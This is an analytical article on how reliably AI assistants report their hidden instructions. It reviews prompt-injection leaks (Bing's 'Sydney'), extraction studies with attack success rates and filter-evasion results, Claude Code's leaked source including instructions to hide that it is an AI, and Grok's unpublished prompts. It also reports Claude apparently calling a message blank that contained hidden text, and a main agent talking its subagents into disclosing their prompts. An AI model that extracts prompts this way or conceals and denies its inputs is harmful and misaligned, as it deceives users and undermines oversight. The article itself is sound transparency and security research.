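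The results are only a rough guide to how models handle questions about hidden instructions. Guo and Wolfe used fewer than three conversations per clause on average and give no separate figure for confidentiality, so a model could score 87% overall and still handle these questions very well or very badly. They also used simple everyday requests and left out trick questions, so the test provides little evidence about the situations in which OpenAI would accept a lie.

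Eric's small experiment with Gemma 4 came closer to answering the question. He had invented the hidden policy, so he could check the replies against it. But he counted how many of the policy's facts the replies revealed, not how often the model denied having instructions or made some up.

How far a "no" can be trusted depends on how often assistants deny rules they have. In a hypothetical group of 200 shops' AI assistants, half have a rule about store credit. When a customer asks each one whether it has such a rule, 90 of the 100 without one truthfully say no. If 10 of the 100 with the rule also say no, 10% of all the "no" replies are false. If 60 of them say no, the share rises to 40%. A researcher estimating the real figure would have to ask the same question many times, with and without the rule in the prompt, and sort the replies by kind. The results would apply only to the model and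 wording tested.

### The message that Claude called blank

In November 2026, Pliny the Liberator, who had just posted the long Fable 5.2 text, caught Claude apparently denying that it had received hidden text. According to 凤凰网, Claude's web app attaches hidden text to each message, and Pliny put a sentence about liking turtles there and sent it. Claude replied twice that it had received only a blank message. Pliny then asked it to guess, without any clues, which animal Pliny liked, and Claude answered the turtle.

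凤凰网 presents this as Claude pretending not to see the hidden sentence and then revealing that it had. The guess is good evidence that the sentence reached the model and affected its answer. The match could be a coincidence, because a model asked to name an animal might sometimes say "turtle" anyway. Repeating the exchange with other animals would settle that, but the article doesn't mention such a test.

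It is weaker evidence that Claude lied. The app normally uses that hidden text for a setting, so Claude may have treated the sentence as data from the software and not as part of the message. In that case, "blank" accurately described the part where a user's words normally appear. Claude may also have ignored the sentence because Anthropic's published prompts warn it about fake messages from the company. Or it may have had no accurate account to give. A word anywhere in the context can make related words more likely in later replies, even if the model fails to report that word when asked.

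Whichever explanation is right, the episode shows that a model can describe a message as empty when it contains text that will influence the next answer. It can't show how often this happens, because the story comes from one person's posts and the article doesn't give the number of attempts Pliny made before getting a result worth posting.

### How an honest answer can be wrong

A model can give a poor account of its instructions without intending to deceive. One cause is training in discretion. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should avoid hinting at hidden messages, mainly to spare users confusion. If someone asks for help rewriting an introduction, the model shouldn't announce that it won't be searching for recent news, because the user never saw the instruction about news. A model trained this way may also avoid mentioning hidden text when someone sincerely asks about it. It may also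 refuse to answer when there is nothing to protect, an error OpenAI calls overrefusal.

A developer's request for secrecy can make an assistant withhold more than the developer intended. OpenAI tells its models to err on the side of confidentiality when a message doesn't make clear what is private, and it encourages developers to mark which parts users may see. If the kitchen shop writes "keep these instructions confidential" at the top of its prompt to protect the rule about store credit, the assistant might also refuse to discuss the 60-day returns policy, which is on the shop's website.

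The recovered Fable 5.2 text would fill a couple of long novels, so any reply that fits in a chat window has to leave out nearly all of it. The user can't tell whether the reply left out anything important. Some of the relevant text may also be missing from the model's context when the user asks. ChatGPT drops parts of very long conversations, and Claude can wait to load tool definitions until it needs them. An assistant might truthfully say it has no rule about refunds, then load one a minute later when the customer asks for a refund.

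Models can also fill gaps with invented text. A language model can disclose its instructions accurately when they are in its context, because it can copy them. If it copies badly, or the instructions aren't there, it can still produce plausible text because its training data included many published and leaked prompts. The result may mix real lines with rules from an older version or another company's product, and the tone may not change where the copying stops.

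Assistants' explanations of their past behaviour are even less reliable. In November 2026 several users claimed that Claude was silently sabotaging their projects, especially in machine learning. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) discusses these claims and argues that a model's apology "isn't evidence of anything". A user who accuses Claude of sabotage may well get an apology, because such conversations tend to go that way and training favours agreeable replies. The model has no separate record of its motives to check before apologising.

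In this case the company was a better source than the model. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it announced that it had limited the model's progress in some areas of AI research during training, and that the model performed at about the level of Opus 5.5 in those areas. That limit could explain some disappointing work without any sabotage. According to 凤凰网, the recovered Fable 5.2 text also instructs Claude to be less sure of itself when optimising code for AI chips, so Claude might be able to report that instruction. But it can't work out from its context what a different training run would have taught it.

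Anthropic had been less open about Fable 5. In the model's system card, which Breunig quotes, Anthropic wrote that certain safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic meant them to make the model less effective at some machine-learning work, and it dropped the secrecy after researchers objected. The methods it listed included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it runs, and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Of these, only a changed prompt would leave any text for the model to read. If a user had asked Fable 5 whether anything was holding it back, it could therefore have checked its whole context and honestly but wrongly answered no.

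## How hidden instructions are recovered and how accurate the results are

Outsiders were checking a chatbot's account of its own instructions against other evidence as early as February 2023. Microsoft announced a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on February 7. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to print its system prompt, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of the Ars Technica article *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). Prompt injection means writing text that leads a model to follow the writer's instructions instead of its developer's.

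Willison (2023) quoted lines in which Microsoft named the chatbot Sydney and told it not to disclose the name. Microsoft also told it not to write jokes or poems for influential politicians, and to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent".

At first nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether the model had invented the text, including the rule about secrecy. Then Marvin von Hagen used a different approach and got instructions that matched Liu's word for word, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft's Bing chatbot AI is susceptible to several types of "prompt injection" attacks*. A model rarely invents the same long text twice in the same words, so the match was good evidence that the instructions were real. It wasn't conclusive, because Bing Chat could search the web and might have found Liu's copy there. Microsoft settled the question by confirming the rules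 to The Verge.

Microsoft soon blocked these methods. Liu suspected that it had only adjusted a content filter and that other ways around it remained.

### Four routes to the text

Liu and von Hagen questioned the model, which requires only access to the chat. Questioning can reveal any text in the model's context at that moment, whoever wrote it. It can't reveal reminders that haven't been triggered, tool definitions that the software hasn't loaded, classifiers or routing. The model also has to reproduce the text, so it may skip, reword or add something.

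An outsider can also infer the prompt from ordinary answers. Researchers have trained programs that take a handful of replies and reconstruct instructions that could have produced them. This avoids refusals because nobody asks for the prompt. The method can recover an assistant's role, tone and main tasks, but it misses any rule that did not affect the sampled answers. It also can't distinguish the effects of the prompt from those of training. For example, the kitchen shop's assistant apologises because of its training, but someone using this method might conclude that its prompt contains a rule about apologies.

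Some assistants run partly on the user's machine, where the user can read the requests the software sends. Zechner (2025) captured Claude Code's requests and replies in full. Claude Code also saves each conversation to disk, but Zechner found that this log omits the system prompt, the tool definitions, and requests to Haiku, a smaller model that Claude Code used for jobs such as writing the whimsical messages people see while they wait. Anthropic allows for this kind of access by letting companies send Claude Code's traffic through a gateway, their own server between the program and the model, and it documents which requests the gateway receives.

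A capture contains the exact text. In March 2026 *Claude Code Tracing* (2026) published the full prompt from version 2.1.86, which begins with a billing line that contains the version number. A model inventing a prompt is unlikely to begin with such a line. Exact text also makes it possible to compare versions exactly. When Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) counted 7 new lines in the system prompt and 26 deleted ones, which left 169 lines, compared with 851 lines of tool text. In text obtained by questioning the model, a missing line might only mean that the model had skipped it.

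Captured requests show what the computer sent in one session, but not what the company's servers added afterwards. They are of little use for browser chats, where the company normally assembles the prompt on its own servers.

The last route depends on a mistake by the company, such as publishing a file or web page it meant to keep private. On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that Anthropic had released the source code of Claude Code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), a routine update included a debugging file that pointed to the complete code, about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The leak came days after the company had accidentally revealed its Mythos model (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks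 its own AI coding tool’s source code*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes it as the second leak of Claude Code's source in just over a year, while InfoQ mentions reports of a third.

The release added less to public knowledge of the prompts than the headlines implied. A commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the prompts were already readable as plain text in the program every customer had installed. The new material was mostly the surrounding code, with its original names and comments, which shows when the software uses each instruction.

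When Claude Code contributes to public software projects, a part of its code called Undercover Mode adds instructions that tell the model not to mention Anthropic's internal codenames or the fact that it is an AI. Someone questioning Claude Code in a private project would probably never come across these instructions. Code can also reveal arrangements that are not instructions. Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, searched the source code for the names of outside companies and found more than 120 across six systems. Some of these systems determine how neatly the output of a company's tool appears on screen, which the model may have no way of knowing.

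But source code can also mislead readers, because it can include instructions that aren't active. The release contained several unfinished features that Anthropic had switched off, including a mode in which Claude Code keeps working in the background while the user is away. A reader could have mistaken these for features already in use.

### The first measurements

Bing Chat's prompt was confirmed only because Microsoft chose to comment. To measure how often questioning works, researchers needed prompts they already knew. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) took prompts from three public collections, gave them to 11 models, and tried to extract them with up to 105 requests per prompt. An attempt on GPT-4 cost less than a dollar.

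A guess at the hidden prompt counted as an exact match if it contained every sentence of the real prompt word for word. It counted as an approximate match if it contained at least 90% of the real prompt's tokens in the right order, with gaps allowed. The choice of measure made a large difference. For one version of the open model Vicuna, 42.5% of the guesses were exact matches and 94.2% were approximate matches. For GPT-4, the figures were 63.3% and 86.0%. The lowest approximate-match rate for any model was 67.9%.

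An outsider doesn't have the real prompt to compare with, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for a way to judge an extraction without it. They reasoned that a model would repeat its real prompt consistently, while invented prompts would vary between attempts. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions to estimate, from the agreement between attempts, how much of the real prompt each attempt contained. When this estimate was at least 90%, the extraction was genuine more than 90% of the time for every model whose results they plotted except the small Alpaca-7B, where it was genuine 80% of the time.

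These results apply to short prompts. One of the collections excluded prompts over 256 tokens, and many of the prompts consisted of a single task. The estimator was also trained on cases with known answers to recognize the kind of agreement that indicates a real prompt. Later researchers still treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, but they don't always use an estimator trained this way.

Zhang and colleagues then tried commercial products. Amanda Askell of Anthropic had posted the system prompt for Claude 3 as it stood on 4 March 2024, so they could check their results against it. Nine days later, they extracted the prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet in several languages and translated the results back into English. The text was close to the official one, but it always lacked the same three sentences, which covered stereotypes, controversial topics and widely held views that Claude disagrees with.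 It also had one new sentence, about Claude's inability to open links or videos.

Zhang and colleagues think Anthropic had probably changed the prompt in the meantime. The new sentence supports this, since a model would be unlikely to make up the same sentence in every language. But a model might also habitually skip instructions about sensitive subjects in every language. Agreement between the extractions can't rule that out, and neither can Anthropic's public archive, because its oldest entry dates from July 2024.

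### Forty-one models out of forty-one

By January 2026 researchers had automated extraction. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent try to extract the system prompts of 41 commercial models, with up to 20 attempts per model. The agent chose from 28 techniques the researchers had devised, favouring those that had worked and those it had seldom tried. The researchers report success with all 41 models, 33 of them after a single request.

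For most of the models they had no real prompt to compare with, so they defined success by a consistency score. A program turns each extracted text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar content. Comparing two lists gives a similarity, which is 1 for identical texts. The researchers calculated one similarity for two attempts with the same technique and another for attempts with different techniques, then took the average:

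consistency score = (same-technique similarity + cross-technique similarity) / 2

Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.891 and 0.856, for an average of 0.874. A score of 0.7 or higher counted as a success. The lowest score of any model was 0.715, so every model succeeded. The number of successes would fall to 37 with a threshold of 0.75, to 30 with 0.80 and to 19 with 0.85.

According to a note on the full results, the researchers recorded the same-technique figure for only 2 models and the cross-technique figure for 32, but the table gives both for all 41.

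The strongest support for the method comes from Claude Code, whose main agent can hand work to subagents, which are helper models with their own prompts. When Zheng and colleagues asked the main agent about its instructions, it disclosed them, then persuaded its subagents, which had at first refused, to disclose theirs. The five prompts totaled 6,973 tokens. The researchers compared the recovered prompt for the subagent that explores a project's files with text that others had taken from the installed program, and found a similarity of 0.94. The wording differed in places, but both versions banned creating, changing or deleting files.

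A second check compared the prompt recovered from Grok with the one xAI had published and found a similarity of 0.89. In a separate experiment, recovered text with higher consistency scores was also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.94. That is useful evidence, but the scores could all be too high and still correlate this strongly with accuracy.

Claude Code and Grok were also easy cases because both had real prompts and disclosed them readily. Results were more mixed for two open-source coding agents, at 0.872 for Gemini CLI and 0.671 for Codex CLI.

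The researchers' own grading of the 41 results supports a much weaker claim than the headline. They classed only Grok's as verbatim. Twelve others contained detailed rules, and the remaining 28 consisted of a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless.

### How models can agree and be wrong

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the score with two replies from an unnamed model. In one, the model introduces itself as an AI assistant that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest and declines harmful requests. In the other, it describes itself as helpful, safe and truthful and refuses to assist with illegal activities. The similarity is 0.891, which the researchers treat as a confident success. But almost any modern assistant would describe itself that way because of its training, so the two replies would agree even if there were no system prompt.

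Many of the 41 models may not have had a hidden system prompt to extract. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' APIs. Developers who use an API normally supply the system prompt themselves, and the paper gives no evidence that each model also had a hidden one. Some may have, as Willison found with GPT-5. But Anthropic's chat prompts don't apply to its API, so the text from Claude Opus 4.5 can't be taken for the prompt that users of the Claude app get. When the agent questioned Claude Opus 4.5, the model described its principles but denied having a document to quote, and it doubted its ability to examine itself. The study counts this as a successful extraction, although the model may well have had no such document.

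Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of them never named the right one. Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI" as its developer. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, named three different makers depending on the question, and still passed with a score of 0.770. The researchers attribute the errors to training on text from other companies' models. If a system prompt had contained the maker's name, most of these models could have copied it, so these answers, too, probably came from training.

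This also weakens the study's finding that nearly all system prompts share the same principles. Of the recovered prompts, 96% mention avoiding harm and 91% mention helpfulness, but those figures may reflect how companies train their models more than what they write in prompts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that, without a public original, the score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Repeating an extraction exposes random mistakes well. If a model miscopies a given rule one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it miscopies that rule in all three of three attempts is one in a thousand. But a mistake that comes from training can occur in every attempt, and the error then raises the consistency score.

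### Longer prompts and agents

Agents' prompts are harder to recover because they are long and structured, and because users often see only what the agent does. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted 150 prompts into five levels of complexity in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*.

| Level | What the prompt contains | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
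| 1 | A role | 100 |
| 2 | A role, plus output formats or tools | 250 |
| 3 | A role, formats, tools and steps of reasoning | 500 |
| 4 | Everything in level 3, plus safety measures | 600 |
| 5 | Prompts from real products, with all of these elements | 4,000 or more |

When the researchers tried an existing extraction method on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the results got gradually worse from level 1 to level 5 on all five measures. They chart the decline but give no figures for each level. Recovery also got worse when software removed the model's reasoning and tool calls and returned only the final answer.

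The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the longer prompts also contain new kinds of content. Some prompts at the top level also come from public collections of leaked prompts, so the "real" text that the researchers scored against had itself been recovered.

Their criticism of the usual measures is more convincing. In one example, the real instruction tells an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. A recovered version that tells the agent to refuse all three tasks scores 84% on ROUGE-L, a common measure based on shared words in order. A version with the right meaning but a different format scores 27%. Even on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words in context, the reversed instruction scores 97% and the correct one 87%.

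Li and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the meaning of whole texts, and add a measure called structural keyword matching. A language model lists the important terms in the real prompt, such as tool names, roles and constraints, and the score is the share of these terms that appear in the recovered text. The table shows the results of their own extraction method on six agents that operate phones, websites or computers.

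| Agent | Similarity of meaning | Keywords recovered |
|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | 82% | 77% |
| AppAgent | 83% | 33% |
| BrowserUse | 86% | 27% |
| SeeAct | 78% | 4% |
| Agent-S | 87% | 35% |
| UFO | 79% | 17% |

Similarity of meaning hardly varies between the agents, but the share of keywords recovered ranges from 4% to 77%. A recovered prompt can therefore cover the right subjects and still lack nearly all the specific terms. Methods that infer the prompt from ordinary answers did worse. One of them scored 73% for meaning on UFO but recovered no keywords. On GPT-4o as a chatbot, the three methods of this kind recovered between 0.3% and 10% of the keywords on average, compared with 31% for the new method.

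The keyword measure also has a weakness, because it counts what is missing from a recovered prompt but doesn't count what the model has added. In the paper's example of an assistant for warehouse stock, the recovered prompt contained every keyword and scored 85% for meaning, but it also told the assistant to consider eight matters, from seasonality to regulatory compliance, that the real prompt never mentions. For the same assistant, an older method produced no prompt, only a stock report with "N/A" for the product and the quantity, and this still scored 83% for meaning.

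Li and colleagues also test how useful a recovered prompt is. A common measure, functionality, compares a model's answers under the recovered prompt with its answers under the real one. They add adversarial utility, the increase in a later attack's success rate when the attacker has the recovered text. On the chatbot, a prompt injection attack succeeded 13% of the time without recovered text and 77% of the time with the best version. However, the researchers also worded the attack differently in the two cases, so the recovered text may not account for the whole increase. A partly wrong text can help an attacker, but someone who wants to know how a company treats its customers needs accurate details.

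### Scoring a ten-rule prompt

Suppose the kitchen shop's system prompt has ten rules of twelve words each, and an outsider recovers ten rules from the model. Eight match the original word for word. The model reversed the meaning of one and replaced another with a rule it made up.

| Rule | Real prompt | Recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Eight rules | The same eight rules |
| 9 | Offer a refund only after the customer has turned down store credit. | Offer store credit only after the customer has turned down a refund. |
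| 10 | Do not discuss legal claims with a customer who mentions a lawyer. | Refuse refunds that a customer requests more than fourteen days after delivery. |

The text fails the strict test from 2023, which requires exact wording, because two sentences don't match. In the approximate test, the eight correct rules contribute 96 matching words. The reversed rule contributes eight, because it uses the same twelve words as the original but only eight are in the same order. The invented rule contributes two, "a customer". The total is 106 words out of 120, or 88%. The threshold is 90%, so any two more matching words would have been enough to pass.

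A score for meaning would probably be higher. Suppose a program compares the texts rule by rule and gives 1 to each correct rule, 0.95 to the reversed one, because it covers the same subject, and 0.55 to the invented one. The average is 0.95. A keyword score would also be high. If the real prompt has 20 keywords and the recovered text lacks only "legal claims" and "lawyer", it scores 90%, and neither the reversal nor the fourteen-day limit lowers the score.

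Counting by rule gives a lower and more useful result. The outsider has recovered eight of the ten real rules, and eight of the ten rules in the recovered text are real, so both figures are 80%. Reports should give both separately because they can differ. If the model had invented five more rules, the outsider would still have eight of the ten real rules, but only eight of the fifteen rules in the text would be real.

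Even a score of 80% doesn't show which rules are wrong. Both false rules are about refunds, which is what the customer with the leaking kettle wants to know about. The shop offers credit first and accepts faulty goods for 60 days, but a customer relying on the recovered text would expect it to offer money first and reject a claim for a 40-day-old kettle. If the model makes the same two mistakes every time, its consistency score will still be perfect.

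### What an outsider can check

Repeating the extraction is the easiest check. It works best in fresh conversations and with different kinds of questions, so that the model can't repeat its earlier reply. Comparing the results rule by rule helps, since a text that is 90% stable may be unstable in the part that matters. A specific, unexpected detail that appears in the same words each time, such as an odd tool name or a precise limit, is better evidence than a general statement about honesty.

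A second person's extraction is stronger evidence if that person hasn't seen the first text, because a question that contains the suspected wording may lead the model to confirm it. Turning off web search prevents the assistant from finding the leak online and quoting it. Two people can still get the same error from the same model, so their agreement mainly rules out a hoax, a misleading question or a one-off error.

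If the company has published part of the prompt, that part can be used to check the extracted text. If the extraction reproduces it exactly, the model was probably copying, and the unpublished parts become more credible. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, had Claude Code turn Anthropic's archive into separate dated files, which makes it easy to find the version that was current on the day of an extraction. Recent changes are a better test than an old prompt, which the model may have learned in training. A sentence that the company added after the model's training ended must have come from the context or from a web search.

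For software on the user's own machine, captured traffic is the best check because it doesn't rely on the model to reproduce its prompt accurately. For example, if Pliny's Fable 5.2 text came from Claude Code, a capture from the same version could confirm or refute much of it. For a chatbot on a website, outsiders usually have to combine the weaker checks. Statistical tests can help show whether a known prompt is in use, but they need a candidate text.

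### How defences change the odds

The simplest defence is an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Two studies seem to disagree about how well it works. Zheng and colleagues gave four models known prompts and measured how similar the recovered text was to the real text. A short request for secrecy lowered the average similarity by 6%, from 0.719 to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A long instruction that described all the known types of attack lowered the average by 18%, to 0.587.

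Li and colleagues found a much larger effect, but only on one of their measures. With an instruction against disclosure, the share of keywords their method recovered fell from 50% to 15%, while similarity of meaning fell from 81% to 73%. This suggests that a simple instruction may protect specific details much better than the similarity scores in *Just Ask* imply. The known prompts in *Just Ask* consisted largely of general principles, so a model could describe itself in similar terms without revealing anything.

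The instruction made no such difference to two of the methods that infer the system prompt from ordinary answers. Their keyword scores were already low and rose slightly, presumably by chance.

A company can also filter the output. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked any reply containing five consecutive words from the prompt. It reduced the success of their basic method to zero on the three models they name. They then had models disguise the text in reversible ways. The small Alpaca-7B could hardly do this, but the researchers still recovered approximate versions of about 72% of the prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, the largest model in that test. A filter that looks for copied words therefore becomes much less useful as models get better at following complicated instructions.

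Some more elaborate defences are meant to detect suspicious requests. Others replace the prompt with an internal code that has the same effect on the model but reveals little if extracted. Replacing the prompt this way requires access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a model through an API can't do it alone. None of these measures stops users from reading requests sent from their own computers.

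Defences can also make a leak less accurate without preventing it. A model forbidden to quote its instructions may still describe them, and a description is more prone to errors such as the reversed refund rule. Text recovered from a well-defended product therefore needs more checking. This is awkward for the company too, because customers may believe a rule it never wrote. Zheng and colleagues advise developers to treat system prompts as effectively public and to limit what the system can do. The kitchen shop, for example, could cap refunds in its payment software, which would work even if every customer had read the prompt.

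## Whether the published prompt is the one in use

A prompt that a company publishes itself should contain no extraction errors, but readers can't inspect the running system to confirm that it uses that prompt. The file may be out of date, or it may be one of several versions, as Anthropic's is. The company's software may also add text from elsewhere that changes the effect of the published instructions. All of this can happen without dishonesty, for example if an employee edits the live prompt and forgets to update the public copy.

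xAI's Grok is the best-documented case. In May and July 2025 xAI blamed offensive replies on instructions that the public had never seen, and by July it already had a public repository of its prompts.

### May 2025: a change that stayed secret

On X, Elon Musk's social network, people can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* One user who wanted to check the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got a reply about white genocide and an anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

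xAI commented late the next day. It said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the reply bot on X. The change told Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. It was the second such admission in three months, after an employee's instruction in February about sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump.

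xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. It also promised to put Grok's prompts on GitHub, where, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025), the public could view and comment on every change.

There was no public file to compare with the behaviour, so outsiders had only the replies and xAI's description. The description explains the timing well, because a prompt change can take effect at once and a company can undo it just as fast. It explains the content of the replies less well. In the reply about Scherzer, Grok called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had called it "imagined". Nobody can work out from such a reply which "specific response" the instruction required, or why Grok gave it to people who had asked about baseball.

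In the same month, Grok said it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered about six million Jews. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) treats this and the South Africa replies as one incident, which xAI attributed to the unauthorised change. An instruction about a single political topic would not obviously produce both. Its text might show whether it did, but xAI never published it, as *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025), a study of how to detect political steering, notes. The new repository contained the prompts xAI chose to publish from then on, but not the one with the instruction.

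### July 2025: the wrong suspect

Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's published instructions. The new version told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users were making that accusation because of the change by the morning of 8 July. That day Grok posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames, recommended Adolf Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white hate", and embraced the name "MechaHitler".

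The published file seemed to explain this. xAI removed the line about political incorrectness the same day, NPR reports, and Willison guessed on 10 July that the new lines had caused the problem.

Late on 11 July xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to an "upstream code path", software that runs before the model, had added old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI said it had traced the behaviour to three lines by running ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the last told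 it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. In xAI's account, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts and to put engagement ahead of its values.

Willison searched the history of xAI's repository and found that the line about offending people had never been in it. So the bot had apparently followed unpublished instructions for 16 hours, while people who read the public file blamed one of the published lines.

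Some evidence supports xAI's account. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. Pacific time ends at 6 p.m. Eastern time the next day, about when Grok, according to Czopek, began calling its earlier posts "an unacceptable error". The published lines had also been in place since the weekend, while xAI dates the undesired replies to the morning after the code update. The explanation was also embarrassing for xAI, because it meant the company's repository had been incomplete less than two months after it promised to publish its prompts.

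But xAI also had a reason to prefer this explanation. Old instructions in forgotten code sound like an accident, whereas the published lines were a deliberate edit made in a week when Musk was advertising an improved Grok. The statement gives no figures from the ablations. It also quotes one instruction in two ways, first as "Understand the tone, context and language of the post" and later as "follow the tone and context". An outsider could test the three lines on Grok in their own prompt, but without the rest of what the bot had received.

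Both sets of lines may have contributed. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt at all, since a small prompt change does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. Willison replied that if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, xAI was looser about safety than its competitors. On 9 July, Musk attributed the behaviour to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". This is compatible with xAI's later account, because the old lines told Grok to match the user's tone.

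### The repository since then

A few days later the repository worked as xAI had promised, and readers could compare an announcement, a dated edit and the bot's answers. Grok 4, a newer model, had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. It also sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes. xAI edited the prompts and announced that the details were on GitHub. Willison found a new rule there against trusting outside sources about Grok's identity, and saw that xAI later added the words "even when asked".

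The case of Grok 4 Heavy, a version available only on a $300-a-month plan, was less clear. An anonymous user reported that, unlike the regular Grok 4, it refused to display its system prompt. Willison first took this for a policy, then reported that it might be a display fault. When another user got Heavy to print a prompt, Willison pointed out that Heavy might have found the regular Grok 4 prompt through a search. A match with the public file would therefore not have proved that Heavy used that prompt.

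Willison also criticised xAI for updating the repository by hand, and recommended software that publishes each prompt automatically when it goes live. That would prevent forgotten updates, but it would have captured the July instructions only if it recorded the final text the model received, because those old lines came from a different part of the system.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of AI companies' disclosures, lists five kinds of prompt in the repository as of November 2025: those for Grok 4 on its website and on X, Grok 3, a feature that explains posts, and the reply bot on X, plus text that xAI adds to developers' API requests. xAI was more open about this added text than OpenAI, whose equivalent for GPT-5 is known only through extraction. The institute writes that xAI regularly releases "the full text of the system prompt"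 for its products, but the July episode showed that a repository alone can't establish this. The inventory is also a year old, so it doesn't show whether the files are still current.

The same month, Grok began comparing Musk favourably with all sorts of people. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to make a model misbehave. The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* found that many of the questions were open-ended. A reader who found no instruction to praise Musk in the repository would have learned little, because the decisive lines in July had been missing from it too.

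### What a dated history can prove

Willison could spot the missing line in July because xAI's repository keeps old versions. With just the current file, he could have seen only what xAI was publishing on 12 July.

Willison's archive makes the same kind of search possible for Claude's prompts. He keeps the dated files in Git, which records successive versions of a file, and a program checks Anthropic's pages for changes once a day. Someone who thinks that Claude Haiku 4.5 became stricter in early 2026 can see that Anthropic revised the model's prompt on 18 January and read what changed. If the stricter answers began in December, that revision can't be the cause.

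The archive can also show that something didn't appear in earlier prompts. Willison ran a script over every recorded prompt and found that Fable 5.1's was the first to contain web addresses outside Anthropic's own sites. All of them were for services that advise drug users on safety. Without the full history, he would have had to rely on memory.

Git normally records when someone saved a change, but Willison's program back-dates each entry to the date Anthropic gives. If Anthropic published a revision ten days late, the archive would still show the official date, and a reader would need another record, such as a log of the daily checks, to notice the delay. xAI updates its repository manually, so a date there shows when an employee changed the public file, but the live prompt may have changed earlier or later.

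An archive of published text also can't show that the text was in use, but a distinctive passage can help test this. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic gives an example of a parent who asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude recognises Sonic, declines to draw him and offers a skateboarding axolotl. Willison sent Claude the parent's request and got almost the same answer, including the axolotl. A model is unlikely to come up with a skateboarding axolotl by chance, so the passage had very probably reached Claude, either in the prompt or through training. The result covers only one passage in one chat, and testing a whole prompt this way would require a similarly distinctive detail in every rule.

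### Comparing answers statistically

Most rules have subtler effects, which a single answer can't reveal. Levin, Cherepanova and colleagues proposed a statistical test for them in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?* (2025). They wanted to help a company find out whether a competitor had copied its prompt, but the same test can compare a published prompt with a product. Kröger and Barkett, who adapted it to look for political steering, describe the steps:

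1. Choose some questions, and put each one several times to a model running the known prompt.
2. Put the same questions to the product the same number of times.
3. Convert each answer into an embedding, the list of numbers that researchers also use to score extractions.
4. Average the lists for each of the two groups, and calculate how similar the two averages are.
5. For each question, mix the answers from both groups, deal them at random into two new groups, and calculate the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
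6. Count how often the random groups are at least as dissimilar as the real ones.

If both sets of answers come from the same model and prompt, it makes no difference which group an answer belongs to, and the real split should look like any random one. The test therefore reports

p = (random splits with a similarity no higher than the real one) / (all random splits)

Suppose the real groups have a similarity of 0.93, and only 4 of 1,000 random splits have a similarity that low. Then p is 0.004, below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the result is that the prompts differ. If 310 of the splits are that low, p is 0.31 and the result is "insufficient evidence". The test cannot show that two prompts are the same. Someone trying to confirm a published prompt can at best find no difference, which can also happen because they asked too few questions or the wrong ones.

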